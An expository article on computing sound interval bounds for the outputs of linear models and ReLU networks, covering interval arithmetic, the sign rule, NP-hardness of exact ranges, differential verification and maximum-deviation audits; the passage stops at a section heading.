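# Interval bounds on the outputs of linear models and neural networks

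## Boxes, interval arithmetic and output-bound queries

Interval bounds are limits that the output of a learned predictor provably cannot cross. Often the input is not known exactly. A sensor has a tolerance, a form has a blank field, an attacker may shift the pixels of an image by a few grey levels, or a planning program can only bracket a future state. Interval methods therefore take a range for each input variable instead of a single value, and return a range that contains the output for every permitted input.

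Numerical analysts developed interval arithmetic in the 1950s and 1960s to compute error limits alongside their results. Its application to neural networks came later. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) credits the first formal verification of a neural network to Pulina and Tacchella, who checked that the output of a network with three hidden neurons always stayed within given safety limits.

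### Predictors, features and boxes

A predictor is a function that turns an input into a number, with its parameters already fixed by training. For example, a courier firm's program might turn a distance and a count of free couriers into a delivery time in minutes. A feature is a quantity that the predictor computes from the input, such as the distance itself or a value that is 1 for trips over five kilometres and 0 for the rest. The predictor then multiplies each feature by a number called its weight. With a weight of 4 on distance, each extra kilometre adds four minutes.

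A linear model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant on top. In symbols, with features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ and weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$, it computes $f(x)=\sum_i \theta_i\phi_i(x)$, where one of the features can be a constant 1. The courier firm's model might be

$$f = 12 + 4\cdot\text{distance} - 1.5\cdot\text{couriers}.$$

A ReLU network stacks linear models in layers and passes the result of each one through the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. (The name abbreviates "rectified linear unit".) The last layer usually has no ReLU. A very small example, with one input and two hidden neurons, is

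$$g(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)+\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x),$$

which computes the distance of $x$ from one half. For any given $x$ at most one of the two neurons is above zero.

Categories must be coded as numbers before a predictor can use them. The usual choice is a one-hot encoding, which has one 0/1 input per category, exactly one of which is 1. In the courier model, weather could be coded as $(1,0,0)$ for dry, $(0,1,0)$ for rain and $(0,0,1)$ for snow.

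A box is a set of inputs defined by one interval for each variable, and it includes every combination of values from those intervals. For example, "distance between 2 and 3 kilometres, free couriers between 1 and 4" is a box. It includes both the longest and the shortest trip with the fewest couriers, even if those pairings never occur in practice. With two variables, a box is a rectangle. A single known input is a box whose intervals all have width zero.

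A box takes only two numbers per variable to store, but it cannot express any relation between variables. The smallest box that contains all three weather codes is the cube $[0,1]^3$, which also contains points that don't encode any weather, such as $(1,1,0)$ and $(0.4,0.4,0.4)$.

### Arithmetic with intervals

Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966) is usually cited as the origin of modern interval arithmetic. Others had already written down rules for calculating with ranges, including Rosalind Cicely Young in 1931. Moore showed that a few simple rules give a general, automatic method of error analysis. Four of these rules are nearly all that is needed to bound a predictor's outputs.

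Adding two intervals means adding the lower ends and adding the upper ends:

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d].$$

Multiplying by a constant $k$ scales both ends, and swaps them if $k$ is negative:

$$k\,[a,b]=[ka,\,kb]\ \text{ if } k\ge 0,\qquad k\,[a,b]=[kb,\,ka]\ \text{ if } k<0.$$

The product of two intervals has its extremes among the four products of endpoints:

$$[a,b]\cdot[c,d]=[\min(ac,ad,bc,bd),\;\max(ac,ad,bc,bd)].$$

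So $[-1,2]\cdot[3,5]$ has the endpoint products $-3$, $-5$, $6$ and $10$, and comes to $[-5,10]$. An increasing function $g$, where "increasing" only has to mean that it never goes down, acts on the endpoints directly:

$$g([a,b])=[g(a),\,g(b)].$$

ReLU is such a function, and so are the S-shaped sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent that older networks use. $\mathrm{ReLU}([-2,1])$ is $[0,1]$.

For the courier model on the box above, the rules give $4\cdot[2,3]=[8,12]$ for distance and $-1.5\cdot[1,4]=[-6,-1.5]$ for couriers. Adding these to the constant 12 gives $[14,\,22.5]$, so the model predicts between 14 and 22.5 minutes for every trip in the box.

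If the intervals going into each step contain the true values, the interval coming out does too, so the last interval is guaranteed to contain the true output. When each variable occurs only once in a formula built from these continuous operations, the result is also exact. In the courier model, for example, the prediction reaches its lower bound of 14 minutes for a two-kilometre trip with four free couriers, and its upper bound of 22.5 minutes for a three-kilometre trip with one. When a variable occurs more than once, interval arithmetic treats the occurrences as if they could vary separately (the "dependency problem"), and the result can come out too wide. For example, each of the two neurons in the small network $g$ ranges over $[0,\tfrac12]$ on the input interval $[0,1]$, so interval arithmetic gives $[0,1]$ for their sum, although the true output, the distance of $x$ from one half, never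 exceeds $\tfrac12$.

Products of two intervals come up when weights are uncertain as well as inputs. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, shrink a network before analysing it by merging neurons within a layer and putting interval weights on the merged connections. In their example, connections with weights 7, 8, 10 and 11 become a single connection with the weight interval $[14,22]$, which is the range from 7 to 11 doubled because two source neurons have become one. Without the doubling, the bound fails in their counterexample, where the original network maps the input 1 to the output 2 but the merged network maps it to 1.

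Computers round numbers, so a computed interval can miss possible values. Take $x$ in $[0.1,0.8]$ and $y$ in $[0.06,0.08]$, so that $x+y$ lies in $[0.16,0.88]$. A machine that keeps one digit and rounds to the nearest would compute $[0.2,0.9]$ and miss the sums below 0.2. Rounding every lower end down and every upper end up prevents this, and here gives $[0.1,0.9]$. Not every tool for neural networks rounds this way. Urban and Miné warn that even methods that decide a property exactly are typically sound only for ideal real numbers, and that floating-point results may differ.

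### The output-bound query

Fix a predictor $f$ and a set $X$ of permitted inputs, which may be a box or some other set. An output-bound query is the request for two numbers $\ell$ and $u$ such that

$$\ell \le f(x) \le u \quad\text{for every } x \in X.$$

Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "output bound" query, along with a related "outcome bound" query, for software agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. Their paper, *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describes an output bound as reflecting only the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the input.

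Any pair of numbers that meets the condition is a sound bound. The interval from minus infinity to plus infinity is sound for every predictor but useless. Methods differ in how close their bounds come to the exact range, which is the interval from the smallest to the largest output that $f$ attains on $X$. A sound bound is tight when it is close to the exact range and loose when it is much wider. For $g$ on $[0,1]$, the exact range is $[0,\tfrac12]$, and interval arithmetic gives the sound bound $[0,1]$, which is twice as wide.

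Even the exact range can include numbers that no input produces. For example, a decision tree that outputs 3 for short trips and 9 for long ones has the exact range $[3,9]$ on a box that contains both, but it never outputs 5. This can't happen with a ReLU network, which is continuous and so takes every value between its minimum and maximum on the box.

### Ranges found by sampling

A simple way to estimate the output range is to try many inputs and record the smallest and largest outputs. The resulting range lies inside the exact range because the predictor actually produced both recorded values. It can therefore be too narrow but never too wide, while a sound bound can only err by being too wide.

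It can be too narrow by the whole width of the range. Take ten inputs, each in $[0,1]$, and the one-neuron network

$$h(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{10}-9.5).$$

Its output is zero unless all ten inputs are close to 1. The corner of the box where it is positive has volume $0.5^{10}/10!$, or about $2.7\times10^{-10}$. A million random draws from the box have roughly a 0.03% chance of hitting that corner, so the sampled range will almost certainly be $[0,0]$. Interval arithmetic finds the exact range in three steps: the sum lies in $[0,10]$, subtracting 9.5 gives $[-9.5,0.5]$, and ReLU gives $[0,0.5]$. The result is exact because each input occurs only once.

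Talvitie and colleagues ran into the same problem with random outcomes instead of random inputs. In their toy problem, an agent walks down a hallway and wins a prize if all the indicator lights at the end come on. The agent's imperfect model gives each light an independent one-in-three chance of coming on. With two lights, the modeled chance of winning is 1 in 9, and forty simulated arrivals will nearly always include a win. With ten lights and no other change to the task, the chance falls to 1 in 59,049, and forty simulated arrivals include a win about 0.07% of the time.

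A guided search does better than blind sampling, but its error is in the same direction. Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate the range by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some moves to worse points to escape local optima, and accepts fewer such moves as it proceeds. The algorithm reflects proposals that would leave the box back inside and keeps the best value found so far. It needs no knowledge of the network's architecture. Rojas and colleagues prove that the search converges to the true extremes in the limit, but a run that stops after finitely many steps returns only outputs it has reached and may miss higher ones. They motivate the method partly by the lack of gradient information in a deep network, which is an overstatement, because only someone limited to querying the network lacks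 the gradient, and anyone who holds the weights can compute it.

Sampling is still useful alongside a sound method. The sampled range lies inside the exact range, which lies inside the sound bound, so when the sampled range and the bound nearly agree, both are close to the exact range. When they are far apart, either the bound is loose or the sampling has missed extreme outputs, and the two ranges alone are not enough to tell which.

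### What happens when the predictor is wrong

An outcome-bound query concerns the real quantity that the predictor estimates, so it must account for the predictor's errors. For the courier firm, that quantity is the parcel's actual arrival time.

Suppose that a bridge closes and trips of two to three kilometres now take forty minutes. The output bound of 14 to 22.5 minutes is still valid, because it describes the formula's predictions and the formula has not changed, but it can't be used to estimate when the parcel will arrive. In an extreme case, a predictor that returns 7 for every input has the exact range $[7,7]$ on every box, which is the tightest possible bound, even though its output carries no information about the quantity it is meant to predict.

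A sensible-looking model can fail the same way. In the hallway problem, Talvitie and colleagues also tried a model that predicts the average brightness of each prize light at the moment of arrival. The best prediction is one third, a brightness that never occurs in the environment. An outcome bound has to contain the brightness of the light both when it is off and when it is on, but an output-bound query on the model at that one known state returns $[\tfrac13,\tfrac13]$, which contains neither.

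Getting from an output bound to an outcome bound therefore takes evidence about the predictor's errors, such as the largest recorded misses in each direction. That evidence comes from data, so an outcome bound is only as trustworthy as the data behind it. An output bound needs no data beyond the predictor itself and can be proved. Talvitie and colleagues use both kinds of bound for this reason. They use outcome-bound queries for the next state and the reward, where the agent's model may be wrong about the world, and output-bound queries for the agent's own estimate of how good a state is, where the agent needs only the number its own function would return.

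### Comparing two class scores

A classifier returns one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. For a box of inputs, the natural question is whether the correct class has the highest score on every input in the box. Bounding each score separately may not answer this.

Let the input $x$ lie in $[0,5]$, and let the scores be $s_1=x+1$ and $s_2=x$. Class 1 always wins by exactly 1. But the exact range of $s_1$ is $[1,6]$ and that of $s_2$ is $[0,5]$, so the two ranges overlap on $[1,5]$. From the ranges alone, we cannot rule out $s_1=2$ and $s_2=4$ occurring together, even though no input produces that pair.

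Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, propose testing robustness from the separate ranges of the label scores. They write that a label is possible for some input in the set "if and only if" the ranges allow a combination in which its score is highest. The "only if" direction is correct, so ranges that rule a label out prove that it cannot occur. However, the example above is a counterexample to the "if" direction. The remedy is to run an output-bound query on the difference $s_1-s_2$, treated as a single predictor. Its exact range in the example is $[1,1]$, and any sound lower bound above zero proves that class 1 always scores higher than class 2.

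### Range estimation with a tolerance

The definition of an output-bound query leaves open how tight the answer has to be. Dutta and colleagues close that gap with what they call the range estimation problem. The input is a network $F$, a tolerance $\delta>0$, and a set $P$ described by linear inequalities, which may be a box or something with slanted sides. The answer has to be an interval $[\ell,u]$ that contains every output on $P$ and overshoots by at most $\delta$ at either end:

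$$\max_{x\in P}F(x)\ \ge\ u-\delta,\qquad \min_{x\in P}F(x)\ \le\ \ell+\delta.$$

Their program, Sherlock, finds the upper end by alternating two kinds of search. The first starts from a point in $P$ and climbs towards higher outputs. Around any input there is a region where the same neurons are switched on, and the network is linear throughout that region. Sherlock can therefore find the best next point there with a linear program, the problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints, which computers solve efficiently. When climbing stops helping, at an output of $v$ say, Sherlock uses a solver to check whether any point in $P$ has an output of at least $v+\delta$. This is a mixed integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each hidden neuron has a 0/1 variable that records whether it is on. If the solver finds a point, climbing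 resumes from there. If it proves that there is none, then $v+\delta$ is a sound upper bound, and it exceeds the true maximum by at most $\delta$ because some input attains $v$. Each round raises the estimate by at least $\delta$, so the procedure has to stop.

Sampling can only underestimate the network's maximum output, so the scheme uses climbing to find a value that the network attains and the solver to guarantee an upper bound. The solver takes most of the computation. Dutta and colleagues report that Sherlock scaled consistently to random networks of 250 neurons with sparse connections, or 100 with dense ones, and they applied it to some networks with as many as 1,500.

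### Why the exact range is NP-hard

For a fixed on/off pattern of the hidden neurons, finding the largest output is a linear program. The difficulty is that $k$ hidden neurons have up to $2^k$ patterns, which is about $10^{30}$ for a hundred neurons. Many patterns never occur on a given box, and good solvers discard large groups of them at once. But because the problem is NP-hard, there is reason to doubt that any method can always avoid exponential running time.

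NP is the class of yes/no problems in which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the input's size. The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "$A$ is true, or $B$ is false, or $C$ is true".

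Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, turn any such list into a small ReLU network whose maximum over a box gives the answer. For $n$ variables and $m$ clauses the network has one input $x_i$ in $[0,1]$ per variable, a single hidden layer of $2n+m$ neurons, and the output

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-\tfrac12)\Big)-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-s_j(x)\big).$$

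Here $s_j(x)$ has three terms, one for each statement in clause $j$. The term is $x_i$ for the statement that variable $i$ is true, and $1-x_i$ for the statement that it is false.

The first sum consists of copies of the network $g$. Each copy contributes at most $\tfrac12$, and reaches it only when $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1, so the first sum reaches $n/2$ only when the input is a truth assignment. The second sum is a penalty that, at a truth assignment, subtracts 1 for each clause that fails and nothing for a clause that holds. The output therefore reaches $n/2$ somewhere on the box if some assignment satisfies every clause, and stays below $n/2$ everywhere otherwise, so a fast method for computing the exact range would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

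The problem remains hard even if the bound is allowed some tolerance. Assume that the three variables in each clause are different and that the clauses have no common solution. Take any $x$ in the box, let $t_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and round $x$ to the nearest clean assignment. Some clause fails at that assignment. Let $S$ be the sum of the $t_i$ over that clause's three variables. At $x$, the first sum is at most $n/2-S$ and the clause's penalty is at least $1-S$, so the output is at most $n/2-1$. The maximum is therefore either $n/2$ or at most $n/2-1$, and an upper bound with any tolerance below 1 distinguishes the two cases. For a larger tolerance, multiplying the output by a large enough constant widens the gap in proportion.

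Sälzer and Lange illustrate an earlier version of the construction with four variables and three clauses: $X_0 \lor X_1 \lor X_2$, $\neg X_0 \lor X_1 \lor \neg X_2$, and $\neg X_1 \lor X_2 \lor X_3$. Setting $X_1$ and $X_2$ true and the others false satisfies all three, so the maximum of $N$ is $4/2=2$. Plain interval arithmetic on the same network takes a few additions. The eight neurons of the first sum each lie in $[0,\tfrac12]$ and the three penalties each lie in $[0,1]$, which gives an output bound of $[-3,4]$. This bound is sound, but it would be the same for any three clauses on four variables in which each clause names three different variables, so the upper end of 4 does not indicate whether a solution exists. NP-hardness is an obstacle to computing exact and nearly exact ranges, while loose sound bounds still take little computation.

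Katz and co-authors, who built the verifier Reluplex, first published a proof of this result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange accepted the claim but found gaps in the proof. One part of the construction was meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 but allowed every value in between. Another step assumed without proof that an input proving a "yes" can always be written down in reasonable space. The repaired proof instead uses the on/off pattern of the ReLU neurons as the certificate, which a linear program checks. The problem is therefore easy when the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. Limiting depth alone does not make it easy, since one hidden layer is already enough for hardness.

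*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. The paper also covers networks with few inputs. With $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ neurons per hidden layer, the function has at most on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ linear pieces. A program can go through them one by one, which is feasible for a shallow network with two or three inputs. Froese and colleagues argue that this enumeration is essentially the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT with $m$ variables needs time $2^{cm}$ for some constant $c>0$.

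That hypothesis is false. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. So it is again an open question whether some method beats the enumeration by a wide margin. NP-hardness does not depend on the hypothesis. The new algorithms are faster than $2^{cn}$ for every constant $c$ but far slower than any power of $n$. P versus NP, the question of whether fast methods exist for NP-hard problems like this one, was still open in December 2026 according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Existing verifiers will not speed up either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the parameters of OpenAI's algorithm that it amounts to exhaustive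 search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer.

### Who puts these queries

Output bounds are used mainly to verify robustness and safety. Urban and Miné group most of this verification work under two goals: showing that small disturbances of the input do not upset the result, and showing that the output is never hazardous. An output bound is often enough to prove the second. Dutta and colleagues mention a controller that might command a car's throttle beyond its rated limits or lock a robot arm. If a sound bound on the command lies within the limits, no input in the set can cause that, even if the bound is loose. Similarly, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal note that if a superset of the system's reachable states does not overlap the unsafe region, the system cannot enter that region.

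If a bound exceeds the limit, the predictor may be unsafe, or it may be safe and the bound too loose, in which case the verifier has raised a false alarm. Exact methods can always determine which is true, but Urban and Miné say they usually take several hours on networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons. Reluplex, one such method, needed more than two days to check one property of a set of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Some exact methods use interval arithmetic as a first step. For example, Ehlers's verifier Planet computes an interval for every neuron, then uses these intervals to narrow its search.

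A fairness auditor can use an output-bound query on a lender's credit model. The auditor fixes an applicant's income, debts and history, lets the protected attribute range over all its categories, and bounds the score. If the bounds are two points apart, changing the attribute alone cannot move this applicant's score by more than two points. To cover all applicants at once, the auditor must bound the difference between the scores of two copies of the model that share every input except the attribute, for the same reason that a classifier needs the difference of two scores. These bounds do not measure how accurately the model predicts who repays.

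Agents that plan with learned models make such queries while they run, sometimes at every step. The agent of Talvitie and colleagues simulates a few steps ahead, tracking a box of possible states, and computes a range for the value it is about to learn from. If the range is wide, the agent gives the simulation little weight. A loose bound therefore makes the agent rely less on a model that may have been good enough. Talvitie and colleagues accept this because a range that is too narrow could let the model's errors corrupt what the agent learns.

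## The worst case of a linear model, found from the signs of its weights

The output of a linear model on a box is largest when every input with a positive weight is at the upper end of its interval and every input with a negative weight is at the lower end. Swapping the ends gives the smallest output. In the courier model, which has a weight of 4 on distance and −1.5 on free couriers, the slowest delivery is therefore the longest trip with the fewest free couriers. This sign rule finds the exact range in one pass over the weights, whereas computing the exact range of a neural network is NP-hard.

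### Why the rule is exact

The rule rests on two premises. The model has to be a sum of terms that each depend on a single input, and the input set has to allow every combination of the inputs' values. Write the model as

$$f(x)=\theta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n),$$

let each $x_i$ range over its own set $S_i$, and let $M_i$ be the largest value of $f_i$ on $S_i$, attained at $x_i^*$.

No term exceeds its maximum, so $\theta_0+M_1+\dots+M_n$ is a sound upper bound on the output. The input $(x_1^*,\dots,x_n^*)$ attains this bound, and it belongs to the input set because every combination of values from the sets $S_i$ does. The bound is therefore exact, and the same argument works for the minimum. If $f_i(x_i)=\theta_i x_i$ and $S_i$ is an interval, the term is largest at the upper end when $\theta_i$ is positive and at the lower end when it is negative, which gives the sign rule.

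The first half of the proof holds for any sum of terms on any input set. The premises are needed only in the second half, where all the terms must reach their maximum at the same permitted input. If a premise fails, the bound is still sound but may be loose.

*On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) applies the general form of the argument to generalized additive models, in which each $f_i$ may be any function of its input. To find the smallest and largest values of a term, a program checks every step if the term is a step function, or every permitted value if the input is a category. The total work is the sum of the work for each input. Some of these models also pass the sum through an increasing function, as logistic regression does to turn a score into a probability. Applying that function to the endpoints of the sum's range gives the range of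 the output, so in logistic regression a score with exact range $[-3,9]$ becomes a probability between about 0.047 and 0.9999.

### Two forms of the formula

The sign rule can do without "if" statements. Split each weight into a positive part $\theta_i^+=\max(\theta_i,0)$ and a negative part $\theta_i^-=\min(\theta_i,0)$, at least one of which is zero. With $x_i$ in $[l_i,u_i]$, the largest and smallest outputs are

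$$\max f=\theta_0+\sum_i\big(\theta_i^+u_i+\theta_i^-l_i\big),\qquad \min f=\theta_0+\sum_i\big(\theta_i^+l_i+\theta_i^-u_i\big).$$

Take $f=2a-3b+0.5c+1$ with $a$ in $[0,1]$, $b$ in $[-1,2]$ and $c$ in $[4,6]$:

| Term | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 0, at $a=0$ | 2, at $a=1$ |
| $-3b$ | −6, at $b=2$ | 3, at $b=-1$ |
| $0.5c$ | 2, at $c=4$ | 3, at $c=6$ |
| constant | 1 | 1 |
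| Sum | −3 | 9 |

The exact range is $[-3,9]$, with the minimum at $(a,b,c)=(0,2,4)$ and the maximum at $(1,-1,6)$. Bayani and Mitsch (2020) write out these two extreme inputs in their paper on *Fanoos*, a tool that answers users' questions about learned systems, and obtain the range by evaluating the model at each. Anyone can check a claimed range the same way. If a weight is zero, its input can take any value without changing the output, so the extreme input is not unique.

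The other form describes each interval by its centre $m_i=(l_i+u_i)/2$ and its radius $r_i=(u_i-l_i)/2$. Moving $x_i$ away from the centre by at most $r_i$ changes the output by at most $|\theta_i|r_i$ in either direction, so the exact range is

$$f(m)\ \pm\ \sum_i|\theta_i|\,r_i.$$

In the example, the centre is $(0.5,\,0.5,\,5)$, where $f=1-1.5+2.5+1=3$. The radii are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which contribute $1+4.5+0.5=6$. The range is $3\pm6$, or $[-3,9]$ again.

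This form shows how much each input adds to the width. Here $b$ accounts for 4.5 of the half-width of 6, so a better measurement of $b$ would help most. Halving its interval would cut the total width from 12 to 7.5. This form also takes less computation when many linear models share the same inputs. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) stack the weights in a matrix $W$ and compute $Wm$ and $|W|r$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values. That takes two matrix multiplications, while the form with positive and negative parts takes four.

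### Subtracting before bounding

Ranges computed separately for two scores can overlap even when one score is always higher, as with the two class scores compared earlier. For $3x+1$ and $3x$ with $x$ in $[0,1]$, the ranges are $[1,4]$ and $[0,3]$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $[1-3,\,4-0]=[-2,4]$. Subtracting the formulas first gives $(3-3)x+1$, which is 1 for every $x$.

Suppose two linear scores have weights $v_i$ and $w_i$. Their difference is a linear model with weights $v_i-w_i$, so the sign rule gives its exact range, which has width $\sum_i|v_i-w_i|(u_i-l_i)$. Bounding the scores separately gives a width of $\sum_i(|v_i|+|w_i|)(u_i-l_i)$. An input whose two weights have opposite signs adds the same amount to both widths. When the signs match, separate bounding adds an extra $u_i-l_i$ times twice the smaller absolute weight, so it works worst on scores that are nearly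 the same.

That is the usual situation when someone compares a model with a lightly altered copy. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) wanted to prove that compressing a neural network had barely changed its outputs. They give the example of $2.1x$ and $2x$ on $[-1,1]$. The difference is $0.1x$, which stays in $[-0.1,0.1]$, but subtracting the separate ranges gives $[-4.1,4.1]$. The accuracy is lost because both terms share $x$, and adding $2.1x$ to $-2x$ loses just as much. They write that interval addition and scaling lose no accuracy but that subtraction may, which is not quite right because subtraction is scaling by −1 followed by addition.

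For networks, subtracting the formulas is not enough, because the ReLUs prevent the $x$ terms from cancelling. On $[-1,1]$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2.1x)$ lies in $[0,2.1]$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ in $[0,2]$. Subtracting these ranges gives $[-2,2.1]$, but the difference stays in $[0,0.1]$. Paulsen and colleagues therefore pair the neurons of the two networks and bound the difference within each pair, layer by layer. In a small example with weights rounded to whole numbers, subtracting the final output ranges gives $[-25.76,22.93]$, and their method gives $[-0.53,6.81]$ in a single pass.

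Given a network and an exact copy of it, ReluDiff proved in under a second that their outputs were equal to within an arbitrarily small tolerance. DeepPoly and ReluVal were built to verify single networks. DeepPoly could not prove this, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties of benchmark networks, and no other tool proved more than 413. *NeuroDiff* (2020) attributes the gain to computing differences before errors have built up in each network.

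Later methods keep this idea but use tighter shapes than boxes. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) tracks the difference with a zonotope, the image of a box under a linear map. The difference starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through an example with two copies of a small network in this way and gets exactly $[0,0]$.

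The trick also works at the last layer of a single classifier network, where the class scores are linear functions of the last hidden neurons. Gowal and colleagues subtract one score's weights from another's and bound the resulting linear function over the box of hidden values. This removes the looseness that comes from bounding each score separately, but not any looseness from earlier layers.

### Features computed from the same input

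Talvitie and colleagues state the sign rule for linear models whose terms are features of the input. They find the smallest and largest values of each feature on the box and apply the rule as if all the features could reach those extremes independently. The bound is always sound, but it is exact only if a single input in the box puts every feature at the extreme that the rule uses.

Let $f=x-x^2$ with $x$ in $[0,1]$, and treat $x$ and $x^2$ as two features with weights 1 and −1. Both features range over $[0,1]$, so the rule gives $[-1,1]$. But an output of 1 would need $x=1$ and $x^2=0$ at once. Since $f=x(1-x)$ is zero at both endpoints and peaks at $x=\tfrac12$, its exact range is $[0,0.25]$. The function is linear in its two features, but the rule's interval is eight times as wide as the exact range because the rule allows every point in the unit square, while the possible pairs $(x,x^2)$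 lie on a curve.

When terms share an input, adding their separate bounds still gives the exact range if all the terms reach their maximum at the same point and their minimum at the same point. For $x+x^2$ with $x$ in $[0,1]$, both terms are largest at $x=1$ and smallest at $x=0$, so adding their bounds gives the exact range $[0,2]$.

The problem also comes up with yes/no features. Suppose the courier firm's drivers take a fast road on trips over five kilometres, and a model has a weight of 4 on distance and −3 on the feature "over five kilometres". For trips of four to six kilometres, the rule pairs the shortest distance with the fast road and gives a range of $[13,24]$ minutes. The model predicts 16 to 20 minutes for trips of up to five kilometres, and more than 17 and up to 21 minutes for longer ones, so the exact range is $[16,21]$.

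In both examples, we can make the bound exact by collecting all the terms that depend on the same input and maximising them together as one function, since the model is then a sum of one-variable terms again. This doesn't work when a feature mixes inputs, as the product $x_1x_2$ does. Bayani and Mitsch analyse a regression model of CPU usage with many such features. It predicts three quantities from five measurements, using every product of up to three factors, which makes 56 features, counting the constant.

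Cutting the box into pieces helps in that case too. For $x-x^2$, the rule gives $[-0.25,0.5]$ on the left half of the interval and $[-0.5,0.75]$ on the right half. Together they give $[-0.5,0.75]$, which is much tighter than $[-1,1]$. With an even number $n$ of equal pieces, the combined bound is $[-\tfrac1n,\ \tfrac14+\tfrac1n]$, so a hundred pieces bring each end to within 0.01 of its true value. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and cutting each of five intervals into a hundred pieces makes $10^{10}$ boxes. Fanoos avoids a full grid by cutting only the boxes that might matter for the user's question, each time along the longest side.

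### Input sets that are not boxes

One-hot inputs violate the premise that values combine freely, because the box around the codes contains points such as $(1,1,0)$, which are not valid codes. A limit on how many inputs may change also violates it, because each input can reach its extreme but they cannot all do so at once. The neurons in one layer of a neural network do not combine freely either, because they are computed from shared inputs, like $x$ and $x^2$. A network also fails the premise that the function is a sum of one-variable terms, because it is generally not such a sum in its original inputs.

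The range of a linear model can often still be found when the set of possible inputs is not a box. Wei and colleagues note that maximising a linear function over any convex set is a convex optimisation problem, which has a closed-form solution for some sets. For example, if the inputs may lie anywhere within Euclidean distance $r$ of a centre $m$, the range is $f(m)\pm r\sqrt{\sum_i\theta_i^2}$. With the weights 2, −3 and 0.5 and $r=1$, that is about $f(m)\pm3.64$, while the box with radius 1 for every input gives $f(m)\pm5.5$. As a fallback, one can use the smallest box that contains the set, but the resulting bound may be loose.

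### Maximum deviation from a trusted model

A lender or a hospital may want to replace a model that its staff understand with a more accurate one. Accuracy on past cases says little about how the new model treats unusual ones. Wei and colleagues propose to search for the input on which the two models disagree most. For a new model $f$ and a reference model $f_0$, they define the maximum deviation as

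$$\max_{x\in C}\,D\big(f(x),f_0(x)\big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two outputs. The certification set $C$ is meant to include every input the model could conceivably receive, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27 °C. Likelihood plays no part because harmful outputs often come from inputs that nobody anticipated.

If both models are additive and $D$ depends only on the difference of their outputs, we can subtract the models first and then bound $f-f_0$, which is also additive. Its maximum and minimum over $C$ give the largest deviation. For two logistic regressions, this works on the scores but not on the probabilities, because the difference of two probabilities is not a sum of one-variable terms. If the reference is a decision tree that tests one input at a time, each leaf covers a box on which the tree's output is constant, so it is enough to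 find the maximum and minimum of $f$ on each leaf and keep the largest deviation.

Wei and colleagues tried this on US mortgage applications, comparing an explainable boosting machine, which is an additive model whose terms are step functions, with a reference decision tree that had eight leaves. The boosting machine's predicted probability of approval was furthest above the tree's for applicants whose debt-to-income ratio exceeded 52% but who had requested a preapproval. The tree predicted a low probability of approval for these applicants, while the boosting machine put a large weight on the request. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's prediction.

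The largest gap in the other direction was in a leaf where the tree gave every applicant the same probability, 0.652. The search moved towards the weakest applicants in that leaf, who had low incomes and loans of at least the full value of the property. An expert might well prefer the new model here, because it separates stronger applicants from weaker ones within the leaf. A large deviation is therefore a reason to look at the input that causes it, and it may be an improvement.

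On a dataset of personal incomes, the search selected capital losses between 1,598 and 1,759, where the new model's curve had a sharp dip. People who report capital losses usually have high incomes, so the dip was probably an artefact of training. Checking only the two ends of the range would have missed it, because the curve is not linear.

When every input has the same radius $r$, the score of a linear model can move by up to $r$ times the sum of its absolute weights. This explains why the maximum deviation of logistic regressions depended on that sum in the mortgage experiments. Giving the boosting machine finer steps had little effect on its maximum deviation, and Wei and colleagues suggest that finer steps add detail to its curves without extending their range. For both kinds of model, the maximum deviation was larger over boxes around the test cases than over the test cases alone.

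Because the method uses boxes, it can include inputs that cannot occur. In the income data, for example, a box can combine "male" with "wife", which is impossible if a wife is taken to be female by definition. If the largest deviation occurs at such an input, it overstates the disagreement on real people.

### Checking coefficients proposed by language models

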